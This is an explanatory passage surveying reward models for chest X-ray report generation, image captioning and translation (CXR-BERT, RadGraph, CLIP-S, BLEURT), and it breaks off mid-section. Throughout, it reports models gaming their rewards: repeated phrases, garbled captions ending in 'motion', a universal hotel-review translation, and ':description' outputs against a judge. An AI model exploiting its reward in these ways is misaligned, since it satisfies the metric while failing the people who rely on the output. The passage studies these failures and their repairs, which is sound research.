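BERTScore hardly changed when a translation named the wrong language, and a similar error in a radiology report could alter a patient's treatment. In *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023) trained a model called CXRMate to write chest X-ray reports. They rewarded it using CXR-BERT, a more specialised encoder trained on such reports.

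CXRMate receives all the images from an examination and, if there is one, the report on the patient's previous examination. It writes a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression section, which sums up what matters most. Its training data came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of reports from a Boston hospital, in which the findings are on average 3.4 times as long as the impression.

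### Matching findings to impressions

CXR-BERT is a Transformer encoder trained on abstracts of medical papers, clinical notes and the MIMIC-CXR reports. One of its training tasks uses the two-part structure of the reports. The findings and impression of the same report should get similar vectors, and those of different reports should get dissimilar ones. With $f_i$ and $m_i$ for the findings and impression vectors of report $i$, a common loss for this kind of contrastive training is

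$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(f_i, m_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f_i, m_j)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all reports in the batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong matches. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.1, the right impression has a cosine of 0.8, and the batch contains one other report. If the other impression has a cosine of 0.3, the loss is only 0.007. At 0.75 it is 0.47. Most of the training therefore goes into telling similar reports apart.

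The task needs no extra labels, because radiologists have already written the pairs of findings and impressions. Training on it should make the vectors encode the diagnosis, which appears in both sections, but does little to make them encode details that impressions usually leave out. It may also separate some texts that mean the same thing. Two healthy patients can both have the impression "No acute cardiopulmonary process", and the loss would still push each patient's findings away from the other's impression.

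Nicolson and colleagues compute the reward by passing the generated report and the radiologist's report through CXR-BERT and a small network on top of it, then taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. They compare whole reports, although the encoder was trained to compare sections.

### Six test sentences

To illustrate the reward, Nicolson and colleagues scored six sentences against one from a real report: "Right lower lobe opacity is worrisome for consolidation, possibly due to pneumonia". An opacity is a pale area on the image, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air. The last column gives scores from RadGraph, a rival reward that compares medical terms.

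| Sentence | CXR-BERT | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reworded, same meaning | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Wrong lobe (middle instead of lower) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Wrong disease (tuberculosis instead of pneumonia) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Location left out | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated finding | −0.03 | 0.0 |

CXR-BERT scores the reworded sentence near the maximum and every wrong or incomplete sentence lower, as a reward with partial credit should. RadGraph scores the correct rewording below two sentences with errors.

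If the policy's greedy output has the wrong lobe and a sample has the right one in different words, the sample's advantage in self-critical training is only 0.07. The advantage would probably be even smaller in a full report, where this sentence is one of many.

Both rewards also penalise a missing location more than a wrong one. CXR-BERT gives 0.92 for naming the wrong lobe and 0.78 for leaving the location out, so a policy that can't identify the affected lobe always scores higher by guessing. A doctor might well prefer the omission, since a wrong location sends the next reader to the wrong place.

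Six sentences are also too few to show that the encoder detects medical errors in general. None of them swaps left and right or changes a finding from present to absent, and either error could matter more than naming the wrong lobe.

### Counting medical terms

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the RadGraph reward. It builds on a dataset of 500 reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 medical terms and 10,889 relations between them. A language model fine-tuned on this dataset finds the terms in a new report and labels each as anatomy or as an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. It also links related terms, such as an opacity and the lobe where it lies.

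The reward is the F-measure of the overlap between the terms in the generated report and those in the reference. In the version that worked best, a term matches if its word and label are the same in both reports and it has a relation in both or in neither.

One of their examples contains seven terms: "right", "lower", "lobe", "opacity", "increased", "infection" and "pneumothorax" (air trapped around the lung), which is marked as absent. An output that places the opacity in the middle lobe matches six of the seven, so precision, recall and reward are all 6/7 (0.86). An output that names the correct lobe but reports the pneumothorax as present also gets 0.86. The formula counts every term equally, even though a pneumothorax can need immediate treatment.

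RadGraph has a separate label for absence, so it can penalise a missing "no". As with BLEU, anyone can see what lowered the score. But the labels come from a neural network that makes errors. The reworded test sentence contains the same six medical terms as the original but scored only 0.5, presumably because the network gave some of the terms different labels or relations.

The formula also does not measure grammar. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that training on it alone encourages word lists such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They therefore weighted RadGraph and BERTScore at 0.495 each and the supervised loss at 0.01, so half of what they call the RadGraph reward is BERTScore.

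With this mixture, their model's CheXbert score rose from 44.8 after supervised training to 62.2. CheXbert is a separate network that records which conditions a report mentions, and the score is an F-measure over five common ones. A model trained with a stricter version, which required the relations themselves to match, scored only 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that this version was too strict, because only 20.4% of the relations in that model's reports were correct and the model received no reward for those that were partly right.

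The trained model almost never expressed doubt. It expressed uncertainty about none of the observations that the radiologists had marked as uncertain, compared with 3.0% for the supervised model, and it stated 30% of them as definitely present or absent. Doctors act differently on "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia". The reward has a label for uncertain observations, but they are rare in the reports, so a model loses little reward by never producing them.

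### CXR-BERT against the other rewards

Nicolson and colleagues compared CXR-BERT with RadGraph and several other rewards. They first trained CXRMate on the radiologists' reports and then gave it one epoch of self-critical training with each reward, repeating every run three times. The test set had 1,624 examinations.

As usual, the generators trained with CXR-BERT and RadGraph rewards each did best on the score they were trained on. The CheXbert score is better evidence for the CXR-BERT reward because it comes from a different network. Training with CXR-BERT gave the highest CheXbert score, even though one of the competing rewards was computed from CheXbert's labels.

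CheXbert was not completely separate from the training, however, because Nicolson and colleagues used its score on validation data to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. This treated all the rewards equally, but it would hide over-optimisation, since they would discard any later checkpoint with a lower CheXbert score.

The comparison also didn't include a general-purpose sentence encoder, and it used BERTScore only in combination with another reward. The comparison therefore supports using CXR-BERT as a reward but doesn't show that CXR-BERT worked because it was trained on radiology reports.

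CXRMate had mixed results against an earlier model by Miura and colleagues, which was trained with a reward that combined medical-term matching and BERTScore. CXRMate's findings scored higher on CheXbert, here averaged over 14 conditions (35.7 against 31.1), but lower on RadGraph (27.2 against 32.0). On reports from Indiana, which neither model had trained on, CXRMate again scored higher on CheXbert (27.7 against 23.4) and lower on RadGraph (29.1 against 33.4). Each model did better on the kind of score closest to its own reward, though CXRMate also had the advantage of seeing previous reports in the Boston data.

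One of the printed cases shows errors that a CheXbert score can miss. The test sentence came from this examination, and CXRMate placed the consolidation in the middle lobe instead of the lower one, the same mistake that had lowered the test score by only 0.08. CheXbert records consolidation in either case. CXRMate also missed a possible nodule of 0.9 centimetres, for which the radiologist had recommended a follow-up X-ray and perhaps a CT scan. It called the outline of the heart "stable", although the patient had no earlier examination to compare it with.

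### A contest scored by the reward

In *e-Health CSIRO at RRG24*, Nicolson, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to RadGraph, training their entry for a report-writing contest on the RadGraph score. The organisers also used this score to rank the teams, so the ranking is weak evidence of better reports.

They also added an entropy term to discourage the policy from settling on a few stock phrases. On the findings in the hidden test set, supervised training gave a RadGraph score of 22.99, ordinary self-critical training 27.29, and the version with the entropy term 28.67. The CheXbert score also rose, from 50.02 to 55.78 and then 57.49. BLEU-4 fell from 11.12 to 10.25 under ordinary self-critical training but rose to 11.68 with the entropy term.

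*Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) also scores the top two systems with GREEN, a metric based on clinically significant errors that was not part of the reward. The winner scored 36.9 and the runner-up 35.2, a lead of about 5%, compared with RadGraph leads of 13% on findings and 10% on impressions. The scales differ, but a smaller lead on GREEN is what one would expect if part of the winner's lead came from training on the ranking metric.

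### Repairing the repetition

The CXR-BERT reward made some of the models repeat themselves, as SimiLe had done in Turkish. This may be partly because the encoder learned to give long findings and a short impression similar vectors, so stating the same finding twice may hardly change the vector.

Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, addressed this with a composite reward. Their model, CXRMate-ED, also uses emergency-department records, such as the patient's symptoms and medicines. For each section, the final version of the reward is

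$$r = 0.45\,\text{CXR-BERT} + 0.45\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.10\,\text{ARN}$$

ARN, the absence of repeated n-grams, is 1 minus the share of three-token sequences that repeat an earlier one. If "no pleural effusion." appears twice in a row and the full stop counts as a token, two of the six sequences are repeats, so ARN is 0.67. The findings have a weight of 0.75 in the total and the impression 0.25.

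The table shows the scores for the findings as Nicolson and colleagues added these parts. RadGraph, CheXbert and GREEN are not part of the reward.

| Reward | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN | CXR-BERT | BERTScore | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 25.1 | 29.6 | 36.9 | 66.0 | 29.4 | 98.5 |
| CXR-BERT + BERTScore | 30.4 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 79.1 | 37.2 | 93.5 |
| Same, computed per section | 30.1 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 78.3 | 37.5 | 94.6 |
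| Same, with ARN | 30.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 | 78.0 | 37.3 | 99.3 |

All three outside scores rose with reward training, which is good evidence that the policy learned more than how to score well on its own reward models. It is unclear how much CXR-BERT contributed, because no run used CXR-BERT or BERTScore alone.

Adding BERTScore did not prevent repetition, since ARN fell from 98.5 to 93.5. This fits the loophole that Jin and Gildea found in BERTScore's matching. The ARN term, with a weight of only 0.1, removed the repetition and lowered GREEN slightly. But ARN detects only exact repeats, so a report could still describe the same effusion twice in different words, or contradict itself, without lowering the score.

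Computing the reward separately for each section mainly helped the impression, whose CheXbert score rose from 28.1 to 31.1. When the encoder compares whole reports, the longer findings probably dominate the vector, so a poor impression lowers the reward only slightly.

None of the added terms helps with rare conditions. After training with the full reward, the model got worse at reporting pneumothorax, fractures and enlargement of the cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that improving on common conditions made the model worse on rare ones. Only five of the 958 test examinations showed a pneumothorax, so one or two patients could account for the drop on that condition. Their explanation is still plausible, because a reward averaged over all reports doesn't reflect how dangerous each mistake is.

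### The same reward in 2026

*ICGF-CXRMate* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the composite reward and its weights but changes how the model uses patient records. The model compresses the records into 16 vectors, which it selects with the help of the X-ray images. This shortens the average input from 374 to 288 tokens.

Reward training raised ICGF-CXRMate's RadGraph score from 28.86 to 33.90, GREEN from 35.25 to 40.00 and CheXbert from 30.90 to 32.34. After the same training, CXRMate-ED reached 30.12 on RadGraph and 36.53 on GREEN. Most of the gap between the two models comes from the new architecture, since ICGF-CXRMate was already 4.86 points ahead on RadGraph before reward training and 3.78 points ahead afterwards.

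ARN fell slightly during reward training, from 95.69 to 95.15, although the reward included it. This may be because the reward scores each section separately, while the reported ARN covers both sections together. An impression naturally repeats phrases from the findings, so the combined score may penalise good reports for this repetition. Tran and colleagues didn't test the reward without its ARN term, so it is unclear whether the term prevented a larger fall.

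### What radiologists thought

Of these studies, only Delbrouck and colleagues' reports an evaluation by radiologists. Two board-certified radiologists compared reports from the RadGraph model with those from Miura and colleagues' model on up to 100 examinations, chosen to include at least ten cases of each abnormality. They rated the reports for correctness, completeness and consistency on a scale from −2 to 2. Both radiologists preferred the RadGraph model on average, but its reports were not consistently better. The two models also had different architectures, so the preference can't be attributed to the reward alone.

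In these papers, no radiologist rated the reports written by generators trained with CXR-BERT. Nicolson and colleagues named such ratings as a next step in 2023 and again in 2024, when they said they were still arranging ethics approval and radiologists' time. Tran and colleagues report no ratings by clinicians and no tests on data from other hospitals.

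## Captions rewarded by similarity to the image

The X-ray rewards all compared a generated report with one written by a radiologist. A caption reward does not need human-written text, because an encoder can compare the caption with the image itself. Ren and colleagues (2017) did this with a network they trained for the purpose. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) instead used CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

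### Why human captions lead to generic ones

Cho and colleagues point out that human captions in public datasets often mention only the most prominent objects. Only one of the five human captions for a photograph of cyclists mentions the Burger King they are passing. A captioner rewarded for word overlap scores best by writing what the captions have in common. For this photograph, the model trained on CIDEr wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which would fit thousands of others.

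CIDEr can rank human captions below machine-generated ones. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) reports a CIDEr of 87.6 for randomly chosen human captions and 97.2 for Show and Tell, an early neural captioner. The network presumably scores higher because its captions are close to the average caption, whereas each person picks different details and words.

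### The CLIP reward

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. They learned to match images with captions in the way that CXR-BERT learned to match findings with impressions. For an image $I$ and a caption $c$, the reward is

$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \times \max\left(\cos(f_I(I), f_T(c)),\ 0\right)$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders. The cosines usually lie between 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

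Cho and colleagues trained a captioner for 15 epochs on human captions and then for 25 epochs on the reward. They used a form of self-critical training in which the advantage is the CLIP-S of a caption found by beam search minus that of the greedy caption. Beam search looks for a highly probable caption instead of drawing one at random, so the resulting update only approximates the policy gradient.

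The table shows their results on MSCOCO. "Image found" is the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right image first among the test images. "Background" is the share of words in human descriptions of the background that also appear in the caption.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Image found | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% | 11.6 |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 13.1 |
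| CLIP-S reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 20.8 |
| CIDEr + CLIP-S | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0 |
| CLIP-S + grammar score | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 21.8 |

Training on CLIP-S doubled the share of images found from their captions, raising it well above the 29.5% for human captions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both the reward and the test used CLIP models.

The background score is more independent, since it comes from a new dataset, FineCapEval, in which five people described each of 1,000 images in detail. But it doesn't penalise wrong or superfluous words, so long captions have an advantage. The printed code also counts a word as found when it appears inside another word, such as "on" in "motion".

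### "Motion position area motionn"

The captioner trained on CLIP-S alone often produced the word "motion". Its caption for a view of an airport begins sensibly with rows of parked planes but ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". A caption for boats on a lake ends in "horizon ear motion", and one for a single elephant ends in "motion stance ear stance".

CLIP was not trained to model language, and its training does little to make it sensitive to grammar. The text encoder has to distinguish one image's caption from the captions of other images, and the objects mentioned are usually enough for that. The other captions rarely include a scrambled version of the correct one, so the encoder gets little training to give scrambled captions a lower score.

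Repeating the names of visible objects may strengthen a caption's match with the image, but "ear motion" is unrelated to boats. Captions for very different photographs end with the same few words, which suggests that these words raise the score for almost any image. Cho and colleagues could have tested this by scoring the captions against the wrong images.

### Teaching the text encoder what a bad caption looks like

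To fix the reward, Cho and colleagues automatically corrupted human-written captions and trained the text encoder to recognise the corruption. Their code alters each caption with one of five operations, chosen at random. The examples here start from "a black dog sleeps on the red couch".

| Operation | What the code does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Copies a run of 1 to 3 words to 1 to 3 random places | a black dog sleeps black dog on the red couch |
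| Remove | Deletes a run of 1 to 3 words | a black sleeps on the red couch |
| Insert | Adds 1 to 3 random words | a black dog train sleeps on the red couch |
| Swap | Replaces 1 to 3 words with random ones | a black dog sleeps on the seven couch |
| Shuffle | Puts all the words in random order | couch the a dog on black sleeps red |

This needs no human labels, but some of the labels it creates are wrong. Deleting "red" from the example leaves a good caption that the training still treats as bad.

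Next, they added a *grammar head*, a two-layer network that takes the text encoder's vector and outputs a probability $g(c)$ that the caption is grammatical. With $y = 1$ for an original caption and $y = 0$ for a damaged one, the loss is

$$-y \log g(c) - (1-y)\log(1-g(c))$$

(Cho and colleagues print only the first term, which would be zero for every damaged caption.) They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the head and the text encoder together on the sum of the grammar loss and CLIP's original loss. CLIP's loss keeps captions close to their images, and the grammar loss makes the text vectors encode repetition and word order.

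Finally, they trained the captioner on the new reward:

$$R(I, c) = 2 \times \text{CLIP-S}(I, c) + g(c)$$

The average CLIP-S was 0.860 for the garbled captions and 0.793 for those trained on the new reward. Doubling this difference adds 0.134 to the reward, while a loss of grammar can lower it by up to 1. The evaluation may have used a different CLIP model from the reward, so the exact numbers could differ, but garbling should no longer increase the reward. Once all the candidates are grammatical, $g$ is close to 1 for each of them and nearly cancels out of the advantage, so the advantage again depends mainly on similarity.

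### Before and after the repair

The repair raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0, not far below the 87.6 for human captions. The share of images found fell from 42.5% to 35.8%, which was still higher than for human captions, and the background score rose slightly.

Cho and colleagues also asked ten people per criterion to compare captions for 50 images. Overall, people preferred the repaired model in 51.0% of comparisons and the CIDEr model in 30.8%. The lead was largest for background, at 53.9% to 25.4%. The repaired model's lead over the supervised model was smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8% overall, and the two were practically tied on relations between objects, at 44.6% to 44.2%. The researchers did not ask about grammar or include the unrepaired model.

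*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) later supplied the missing comparison. People compared captions from both of Cho and colleagues' models with captions from the paper's own model, DiCO. Counting ties as half, they found the unrepaired model's caption more helpful than DiCO's to someone who can't see the image in 11.2% of comparisons, and the repaired model's in 41.3%. For correctness, the shares were 17.9% and 36.7%.

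The repaired captions still contain mistakes that don't resemble random damage. For the airport, the model wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". This caption mentions the wet ground, which the CIDEr model had missed, but planes don't park on a terminal. Another caption describes a single zebra as "standing together".

### Self-Cap

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, found the same breakdown in their captioners. They tried CLIP-S and PAC-S, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human captions plus matching image-caption pairs with machine-generated captions or images. Their own method, Self-Cap, instead fine-tunes CLIP on captions from models that had already broken down. The table shows results with one set of image features.

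| Training | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 112.4 | 1.47 |
| CLIP-S reward | 1.1 | 11.17 |
| PAC-S reward | 40.7 | 5.08 |
| Self-Cap reward | 81.4 | 2.63 |

PAC-S agrees better with human ratings than CLIP-S does, but the extra image-caption pairs used to train it are all meant to match. They add examples of acceptable captions and none of the repetitive captions that a policy produces when trained with a CLIP reward.

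To get such examples, Moratelli and colleagues trained one captioner on CLIP-S and another on PAC-S, using versions of both scores that also consult the references. Each wrote a caption $Z$ for every image. In a batch of $N$ images, CLIP then had to pick the human caption $T_i$ of image $I_i$ out of $N$ human captions and $2N$ bad ones. With $s$ for the cosine similarity, the loss for the image is

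$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(I_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(I_i,T_j)/\tau) + \sum_j \sum_{k=1}^{2} \exp(s(I_i,Z_j^k)/\tau)}$$

Fine-tuning keeps the usual loss for matching captions to images but computes it without the bad captions. After fine-tuning, the reward is the similarity score alone, without a grammar term.

Moratelli and colleagues also tried captions they had damaged by rule, much as Cho and colleagues had. With only these as negatives, CIDEr reached 41.2, about the same as with PAC-S. Adding them to the self-generated negatives lowered CIDEr from 81.4 to 60.4.

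Self-generated captions are probably better negative examples than damaged ones because CLIP wrongly gives them high scores. Like SimiLe's encoder, CLIP learns little from negatives that already score clearly lower than the human caption. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and a damaged caption has a cosine of 0.25 while the original has 0.30, the loss from this pair is only 0.007. Yet the gap is worth just 0.125 in the reward, which a policy could make up by adding a few visual words. Captions from a broken-down model can score above the human caption, so the loss is large until the encoder ranks them lower.

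Self-Cap did not eliminate repetition. With the image features that Cho and colleagues used, its captions averaged 2.71 repeated words, compared with 1.54 for the grammar-head model, and the CIDEr scores were about equal (72.0 and 71.0). Moratelli and colleagues ran only one round of training, so they never trained the reward model to correct whatever weaknesses the new captioner learned to exploit. They report no human ratings.

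### Changing the encoder or adding a term

A separate reward term is meant to outweigh the encoder's errors without correcting them. Each part's contribution to the reward is easy to see, but someone has to choose the weights, and the term only addresses the fault it was designed for. For example, SimiLe's length penalty did not stop repetition in Turkish.

Retraining the encoder changes which captions score highest. It can lower the scores of captions with faults that nobody has named, provided those faults occur in the training examples. However, it may also change the scores of good captions in ways that are hard to notice, and one can't tell from a low score which fault caused it.

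Cho and colleagues both retrained the text encoder and added $g$ to the reward, but they didn't test either change alone. The poor result with rule-damaged captions in the Self-Cap study suggests that $g$ accounted for most of the improvement, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The added term can also be an older word-overlap score, such as CIDEr. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a captioner with a compressed version of CLIP as the reward and again got repeated visual words, with a CIDEr of 47.2 compared with 114.5 for a CIDEr reward. An equal mix of CIDEr and a version of their score that includes references reached a CIDEr of 118.7. But the mix raised the similarity score only from 76.3 to 77.7, while similarity alone had raised it to 82.3. Cho and colleagues' mix of CIDEr and CLIP-S also kept little of the gain in image retrieval.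 Mixing in CIDEr preserves the grammar but loses most of the extra detail, and it requires references again.

DiCO leaves the score alone and restrains the policy instead. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and an evaluator such as CLIP-S picks the best one, $c_w$. With $p_0$ for the starting captioner, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(c_w \mid I)}{p_0(c_w \mid I)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i \log\frac{p_\theta(c_i \mid I)}{p_0(c_i \mid I)}\right)$$

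The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that scored further below the best one. The loss comes from the same objective as a reward with a KL penalty, and $\beta$ controls how far the captioner may move.

With unrepaired CLIP-S, DiCO reached a CIDEr of 78.9, compared with 3.1 for self-critical training on the same image features. A grammar classifier accepted 96.1% of DiCO's captions and 24.7% of those from self-critical training. So an encoder insensitive to grammar can still be useful if the policy stays close to a captioner that already writes well. The KL term may not account for all of the improvement, because DiCO also replaces reinforcement learning with ranking.

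### Longer captions in 2025 and 2026

Newer captioning models write whole paragraphs, but CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, too few for captions of that length. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares 22,000 captions, averaging 150 words, with slightly altered versions. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after CLIP's limit, so the score didn't change. Over all pairs, the median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

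Most recent work therefore uses language models to check what a caption contains. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer multiple-choice questions about an image from its caption alone. The reward for GRPO was the share of correct answers. They kept only questions that a vision model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so that the answers would have to come from the caption.

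A captioner with 3 billion parameters improved from 39.9 to 48.3 on a set of question-answering tests, matching a model with 72 billion. These tests work the same way as the reward, so they favour this captioner. Better evidence is that when Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in an existing dataset with their own, models trained on it improved from 57.1 to 59.9 on average over 12 benchmarks.

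They also tried using a vision-language model to grade the captions directly, and the policy exploited this as well. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and training against it ended with the output ":description". Another gave higher scores to long ones, and the captioner padded its text with passages unrelated to the image. The question-answering reward does not penalise a false detail if no question depends on it.

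Three papers from 2026 try to check more of the caption. *CCCaption* gives one score for how many of the facts in the image the caption covers and another for how many of the caption's claims are true of the image. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* combines a checklist, a test for generic sentences, and a KL penalty. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, a judge lists the differences between the caption and a reference, then checks each one against the image, so the captioner loses no reward for contradicting the reference when the image shows that it is wrong.

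## How training against BLEURT broke a translation model (2023)

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-German model on scores from BLEURT, a translation metric. The model ended up translating over a third of its test sentences as the same hotel review. This is more surprising than captioners exploiting CLIP, because BLEURT learned from people's ratings of real translations, while CLIP's training taught it little about good writing.

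### A scorer that reads both texts together

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built the metric on BERT. Like PrefBERT, it reads the reference $y^*$ and the output $y$ together and learns to predict human ratings. A linear layer computes the rating from $v$, a single vector for both texts:

$$r = w \cdot v(y^*, y) + b$$

Like a similarity encoder, BLEURT uses a pretrained network to compare an output with a reference. But it doesn't produce a separate vector for each text or compute their cosine similarity.

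Only 5,360 human ratings were available for the 2017 version of the task, so Sellam and colleagues first trained BLEURT on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs. They made these by taking sentences from Wikipedia and replacing words with BERT's guesses, deleting words, or translating the sentences into another language and back. BLEURT learned to predict several existing scores for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. After the team fine-tuned it on the human ratings, its correlation with human judgment on the 2017 data averaged 81.8, compared with 73.2 for BERTScore and 47.5 for BLEU.

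In all the synthetic pairs, one text is an altered version of the other. In the rated pairs, one text is a reference translation and the other is a system's attempt to translate the same sentence. The original BLEURT was therefore trained on very few pairs of unrelated texts, whereas encoders like SIM and CXR-BERT were trained to tell related texts from unrelated ones. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, a later version that handles other languages and may have been trained on different data.

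### Seven rewards for one translation model

Yan and colleagues trained small Transformers to translate English to and from German, Chinese or Finnish. They started with ordinary likelihood training on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs, then used minimum risk training with 12 candidate translations per sentence and a different metric as the reward in each run.

Besides BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, they tested COMET and UniTE. Like BLEURT, these two were trained to predict human ratings, but they build on a different pretrained encoder, XLM-RoBERTa. COMET takes the source sentence as input along with the reference and the output, and they tried UniTE with and without the source. BARTScore uses no human ratings and measures how probable a text is according to BART, a pretrained text generator.

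The table shows the English-to-German results. BLEU was 28.4 before reward training, and the BLEU column converts the printed percentage changes into scores.

| Reward | Change in the reward | BLEU afterwards | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00% | 28.4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BERTScore | +0.69% | 28.6 | +0.69% | +4.61% |
| BARTScore | +92.15% | 0.0 | −176.84% | −574.39% |
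| BLEURT | +14.96% | 0.0 | −107.48% | −435.00% |
| COMET | +13.38% | 24.2 | −3.01% | +13.38% |
| UniTE, without source | +19.11% | 19.4 | −11.51% | +2.66% |
| UniTE, with source | +21.72% | 17.3 | −15.27% | −4.28% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. For example, a COMET score of 0.40 that falls by 435% ends at −1.34. BARTScore is a log-probability and therefore always negative, so a gain of 92% means it moved most of the way to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

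The run trained on BERTScore was stable and made small gains on the other metrics. However, Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run, which came after only 100 steps for BERTScore and 5,750 for BLEURT. The table therefore compares models with very different amounts of reward training.

Yan and colleagues consider COMET and UniTE the more robust metrics, and suggest that BLEU fell because the models chose different words with a similar meaning. That may explain the 4-point drop in BLEU after training against COMET. The drop of 9 to 11 points after training against UniTE is harder to explain by wording alone, and there were no human ratings to check the explanation.

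### The hotel review

The most frequent output of the model trained against BLEURT twice praises a hotel's location and obliging staff. It contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". The model produced this output for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differs only in one capital letter for another 386. Together, the two versions make up 36% of the model's output.

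BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was an English sentence about sunshine. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1, so these are high for a text unrelated to the reference and in a different language. Yan and colleagues call such an output a *universal translation* because it scores well against any reference.

The other outputs were also repetitive. Yan and colleagues measured variety by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the test outputs that consist of sentence $i$. The BLEURT model's entropy was 6.58, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. If the 1,928 outputs other than the two reviews had all been different, the entropy would have been 8.28.

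The damage depended on the direction of translation:

| Direction | Change in BLEURT | Steps to the highest BLEURT | BLEU before and after | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +14.96% | 5,750 | 28.4 / 0.0 | −435.00% |
| English to Chinese | +28.97% | 3,500 | 37.2 / 1.2 | −349.43% |
| English to Finnish | +2.19% | 1,400 | 28.7 / 14.0 | −8.02% |
| German to English | +0.36% | 100 | 31.4 / 31.0 | +2.58% |
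| Chinese to English | +1.65% | 550 | 45.4 / 42.2 | +11.99% |
| Finnish to English | +0.29% | 250 | 38.1 / 36.7 | +0.98% |

BLEURT rose by less than 2% and peaked early when the translations remained usable, but it kept rising for thousands of steps and gained far more when they collapsed. An unusually large gain in BLEURT is therefore a warning sign, especially when the model already translates well and has little room to improve. The sign isn't reliable, though, since English-to-Finnish lost half its BLEU while BLEURT rose by only 2.19%.

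### "Mallorca! Mallorca!"

The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often produced only "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Its two most frequent outputs, which differed in the number of repetitions, appeared 141 and 137 times.

Repetition is easy to predict, so a metric based on probability can score it highly. Suppose the first "Mallorca!" has a log-probability of −10 and each of the next 19 has −0.1. The average is then about −0.6 per word. A sensible, ordinary sentence whose words each have a log-probability of −2 would score worse.

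For translations into English, BARTScore combined the probability of the output given the reference with the probability of the reference given the output. When Yan and colleagues used only the second as the reward, training produced *universal suffixes*, endings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score. These endings resemble the captions that ended in "motion". They are harder to notice than a complete collapse because most of the sentence is still right.

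### Common sentences and careless metrics

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the training corpus. The English-German data contain many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could easily produce one. They suspect that BLEURT tolerates such text because its own training data came partly from the same corpus.

This explains why the model converged on a hotel review rather than some other text, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the high score. The German-to-English model was trained on the same corpus and did not collapse under BLEURT, while the English-to-Chinese model collapsed after training on a different one. Yan and colleagues do not report removing the reviews and training again, which could have tested the explanation.

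Their other explanation is how each metric computes its score. BLEU and BERTScore match parts of the two texts, BARTScore measures probability, and BLEURT, COMET and UniTE predict a rating. This explanation clearly fits BARTScore, which gives high scores to text that is easy to generate. It explains BLEURT's failure less well, because UniTE without the source also predicts a rating from the output and reference alone but produced no universal translation. BLEURT and UniTE differ in their pretrained networks and training data, so one of these differences probably matters too. BLEURT began as an English metric, which may be why it held up better on English output.

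The collapse probably spread through the candidate translations. A few training sentences would have had candidates that sounded like hotel reviews, and BLEURT scored them too highly. Raising their probability also made similar phrases more likely for other inputs, because the same parameters translate every sentence. Once all 12 candidates for a sentence were versions of the review, there was no correct translation left to reinforce. Shen and colleagues had included the reference among the candidates, which might have slowed the collapse.

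### Adding a likelihood loss or a second metric

One repair was to keep some ordinary likelihood training in the objective:

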